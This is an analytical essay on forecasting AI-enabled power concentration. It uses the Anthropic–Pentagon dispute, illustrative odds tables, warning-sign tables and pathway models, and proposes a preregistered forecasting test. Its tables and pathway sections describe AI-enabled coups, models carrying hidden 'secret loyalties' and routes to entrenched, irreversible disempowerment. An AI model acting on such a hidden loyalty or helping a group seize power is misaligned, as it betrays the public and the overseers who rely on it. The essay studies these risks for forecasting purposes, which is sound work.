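A forecaster first has to choose an event. Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2028, the US executive uses AI to do something that a final court order forbids and continues for at least 30 days. The threats and the bans are actor-level signals about the government's conduct. How willing the courts are to stop the executive, and how quickly they do so, are structural indicators.

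The San Francisco court blocked the measures before it within three weeks of the lawsuit, and by August the government had obeyed for more than five months. The Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and took 200 days to rule. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Department of War had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. Even a win for Anthropic that month would have come too late to prevent the switch.

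The 90% figure is also a rare measurement of how long a large institution needs to change AI supplier, which is around six months for most of the work. That should reassure a department that fears dependence on one company and worry anyone who hopes that companies will restrain governments. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and Lin agreed that the department may choose whichever vendor it likes. A less concentrated market weakens a company's hold over the state, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a supplier that won't refuse. The restrictions were already a weak check, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude.

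The easiest mistake in this case is to count one decision several times. The eight agencies were all following one presidential order, which should count once, however many agencies carry it out or newspapers report it. A forecaster who treated each agency's decision as a separate signal that doubles the odds would multiply the odds by 256 and raise a risk of 0.5% to 56%.

Other duplicates are harder to spot. The government's compliance with the injunction is evidence about both its conduct and the strength of the courts, so the forecaster has to count it only once, here under the courts. V-Dem's experts will probably take the dispute into account when they score American institutions for 2026, so anyone who adopts those scores in 2027 should drop the dispute as a separate signal. In June a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling or modifying, without the government's approval, models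 that the armed forces depend on. The memo was a signal when it came out, but by next year it will be part of the rules suppliers operate under.

A forecaster should also have two people code each event from different sources. For example, Clearinghouse's summary states that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a risk. Bot Mutiny and Constantin report the opposite, so the summary has probably lost a "not". Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement must accept the department's demands or risk the same label. That warning is among the most useful parts of the case for a forecaster because it can be checked against what happens to the next supplier.

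### Where the readings differ

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon "a warning shot". Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) takes it as a sign of how far the administration will go to bring technology companies into line. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, sees the danger in the company instead, arguing that no company should dictate the terms of war, least of all one that thinks its technology could end the world. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the department in the Washington case.

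They are worried about partly different events, which need separate forecasts. Thayer fears a company that escapes the control of an elected government, while Stead and Hobbs fear any small group, which could include the government, that uses AI to gain power over everyone else. The facts are fairly reassuring about Thayer's concern, because Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier and couldn't switch off the models it had delivered.

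The podcaster Robert Wiblin argues that most people agree Hegseth could have ended the contract, and that the objection is to a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. A University of Oxford comment also calls the use of the label against an American company a marked departure from past practice, but adds that the gaps in governing military AI are older than this administration.

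Here is how much the reading matters for the event defined above, with invented numbers. The courts' record changes the starting probability, which was 0.5%, and the government's conduct then multiplies the odds:

| Reading | Start, after the rulings | Odds multiplied by | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government was choosing a supplier | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| It used coercion, and the courts mostly held | 0.3% | 4 | 1.2% |
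| It used coercion, and the courts mostly gave way | 0.8% | 4 | 3.1% |

The most worried reader's final estimate of the risk is six times the least worried reader's. But both should support a safeguard that is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.3%, such as requiring the department to keep records of how it uses AI on Americans. Neither should support a safeguard that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. Their disagreement matters for measures with thresholds in between.

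The multiplier of 4 is the weakest number in the table because no American company had received this label before, so no earlier cases show how often such a dispute leads to nothing. The government also isn't a single actor. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior defense official reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Constantin notes that the AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems and that a European developer would have only its contract to rely on. A dispute like this in Europe might therefore produce no court case, and a log of court cases would then make Europe look calmer than it is.

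### Warning signs and pathways

Forecasters can start from published lists instead of inventing signals for each case. Davidson and colleagues, for example, name three risk factors: loyalty to one leader, secret loyalties and exclusive access. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses coups by heads of state separately from coups by companies. Stead and Hobbs take a broader view and require three things for an extreme concentration of power: AI helps a small group gain power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse.

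Most entries on these lists are structural. They describe what would make a coup easier, and a country could meet several of them for years without having one. Stead and Hobbs report, for example, that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, which by itself puts that market's HHI at 6,889 or more. That figure can't show that anyone is planning anything. To forecast timing, each condition needs a matching event with a date, such as these:

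| Condition | Structural indicator | Signal with a date |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | How many offices must approve changes to the government's AI | A leader asks for a system that only they can instruct |
| Secret loyalties | Whether outsiders may inspect how developers train models | An inspector finds a hidden loyalty, or a developer refuses an inspection |
| Exclusive access | Whether the legislature and courts can use the same models as the executive | The executive withdraws a model from them |
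| Control of AI by coercion | Whether a developer can refuse and get a quick hearing | A threat such as Hegseth's ultimatum |
| Entrenchment | Whether a new government could replace the AI within a year | A leader postpones an election or removes the power to switch systems off |

The fourth row comes from Stead and Hobbs, who include seizing control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion among the ways a group could gain power. The Anthropic dispute fits this row better than the others. A demand for "all lawful uses" differs from a demand for AI loyal to one leader, because the law still sets a limit, but someone other than the supplier then has to enforce that limit.

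Pathway models go further than lists by putting the steps in order. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six risks from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats capabilities as the hazard partly because AI companies test for them. Other sources of risk, which can include weak institutions, enter along the pathway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts more emphasis on barriers to harm. In its main sequence, a harmful process has real effects, spreads, and outlasts attempts to stop it and then attempts to recover. It traces a separate route to permanent disempowerment, in which people hand over authority, lose real influence, and then lose any way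 of regaining it.

Neither model comes with probabilities, but a forecaster can add them by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a leader tries to seize power with AI, a 50% chance that the leader then gets control of the necessary systems, and a 20% chance that the courts, army and legislature then fail to stop it:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1%

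This shows which numbers each piece of evidence changes. A threat against a developer changes the first two, and the courts' record changes the third.

The third number, the chance that the checks fail if a leader tries, is easy to set too low. Leaders are more likely to try when the courts already look weak, so the checks may fail much more often in those cases than they would in an ordinary year. If the chance is 60% instead of 20%, the risk triples to 3%. Long chains can also make the estimate too low, because six steps at 50% each multiply to under 2% even when nobody has good evidence for any of them. The total risk also includes other routes that the chain leaves out.

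### A test that could settle the argument

People who want to watch institutions and people who want to watch AI systems could test their views on the same questions. Each question needs a deadline and a named source for the answer:

| Question | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Will the full appeals court agree to rehear Anthropic's case? | 30 June 2027 | The court's docket |
| Will this agency formally drop a duty because of volume? | 31 December 2027 | The agency's notices |
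| Will this agency's backlog double? | 31 December 2027 | The agency's monthly figures |
| Will this country fall to a lower V-Dem category in 2027? | V-Dem's 2028 report | V-Dem |

The questions about agencies are more useful than the one about the rehearing because the organisers can ask them about hundreds of institutions. The rehearing will be decided only once, and the question about it mostly tests legal knowledge.

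The organisers would preregister the test by publishing the indicators, signals, coding rules and formulas before it begins, so that nobody can adjust them later. They would make four forecasts for each question: one from the base rate, one from structural indicators, one from signals (including AI capability test results), and one from indicators and signals together. Fixed formulas suit this better than human forecasters, because a person making the signals-only forecast can't forget structural facts they already know, such as one agency having three inspectors.

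The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Skill = 1 − (score ÷ score of the base-rate forecast)

Zero skill means that the forecasts were no better than the base rate, and 1 means that they were perfect.

The test has to be large. Suppose 10% of a group of structurally similar agencies fail each year, and a signal appears before half of the failures and in a sixth of the other cases. By Bayes' rule, an agency's risk is 25% with the signal and about 6% without it. The signal improves the Brier score only from 0.090 to 0.084, a skill score of about 6%. The organisers would need around 900 forecasts and 90 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. They could get these by following 300 agencies for three years, for instance.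 They couldn't run such a test on coups, so they would have to rely on partial outcomes such as backlogs and dropped duties.

Failures that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures. If one faulty AI model stops 40 agencies on the same day, that is closer to one event than to 40, so the organisers should check whether the result holds when they leave out each developer in turn. They should also add a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. When a breakdown happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 2%, although it gave the breakdown one-twentieth of the probability.

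Each side should commit beforehand to what results would change its mind. Forecasts three months ahead and two years ahead need separate scores, because actor-level signals should do better over three months and structural indicators over two years. If adding structural indicators to signals does not reliably improve forecasts at either range, in a test large enough to detect an improvement, forecasters can stop collecting them. AI Futures Project's argument implies that the condition of institutions will matter less as AI becomes more capable. If so, the improvement from adding structural indicators should shrink with each generation of AI models, and the organisers could start testing for that within a few years.
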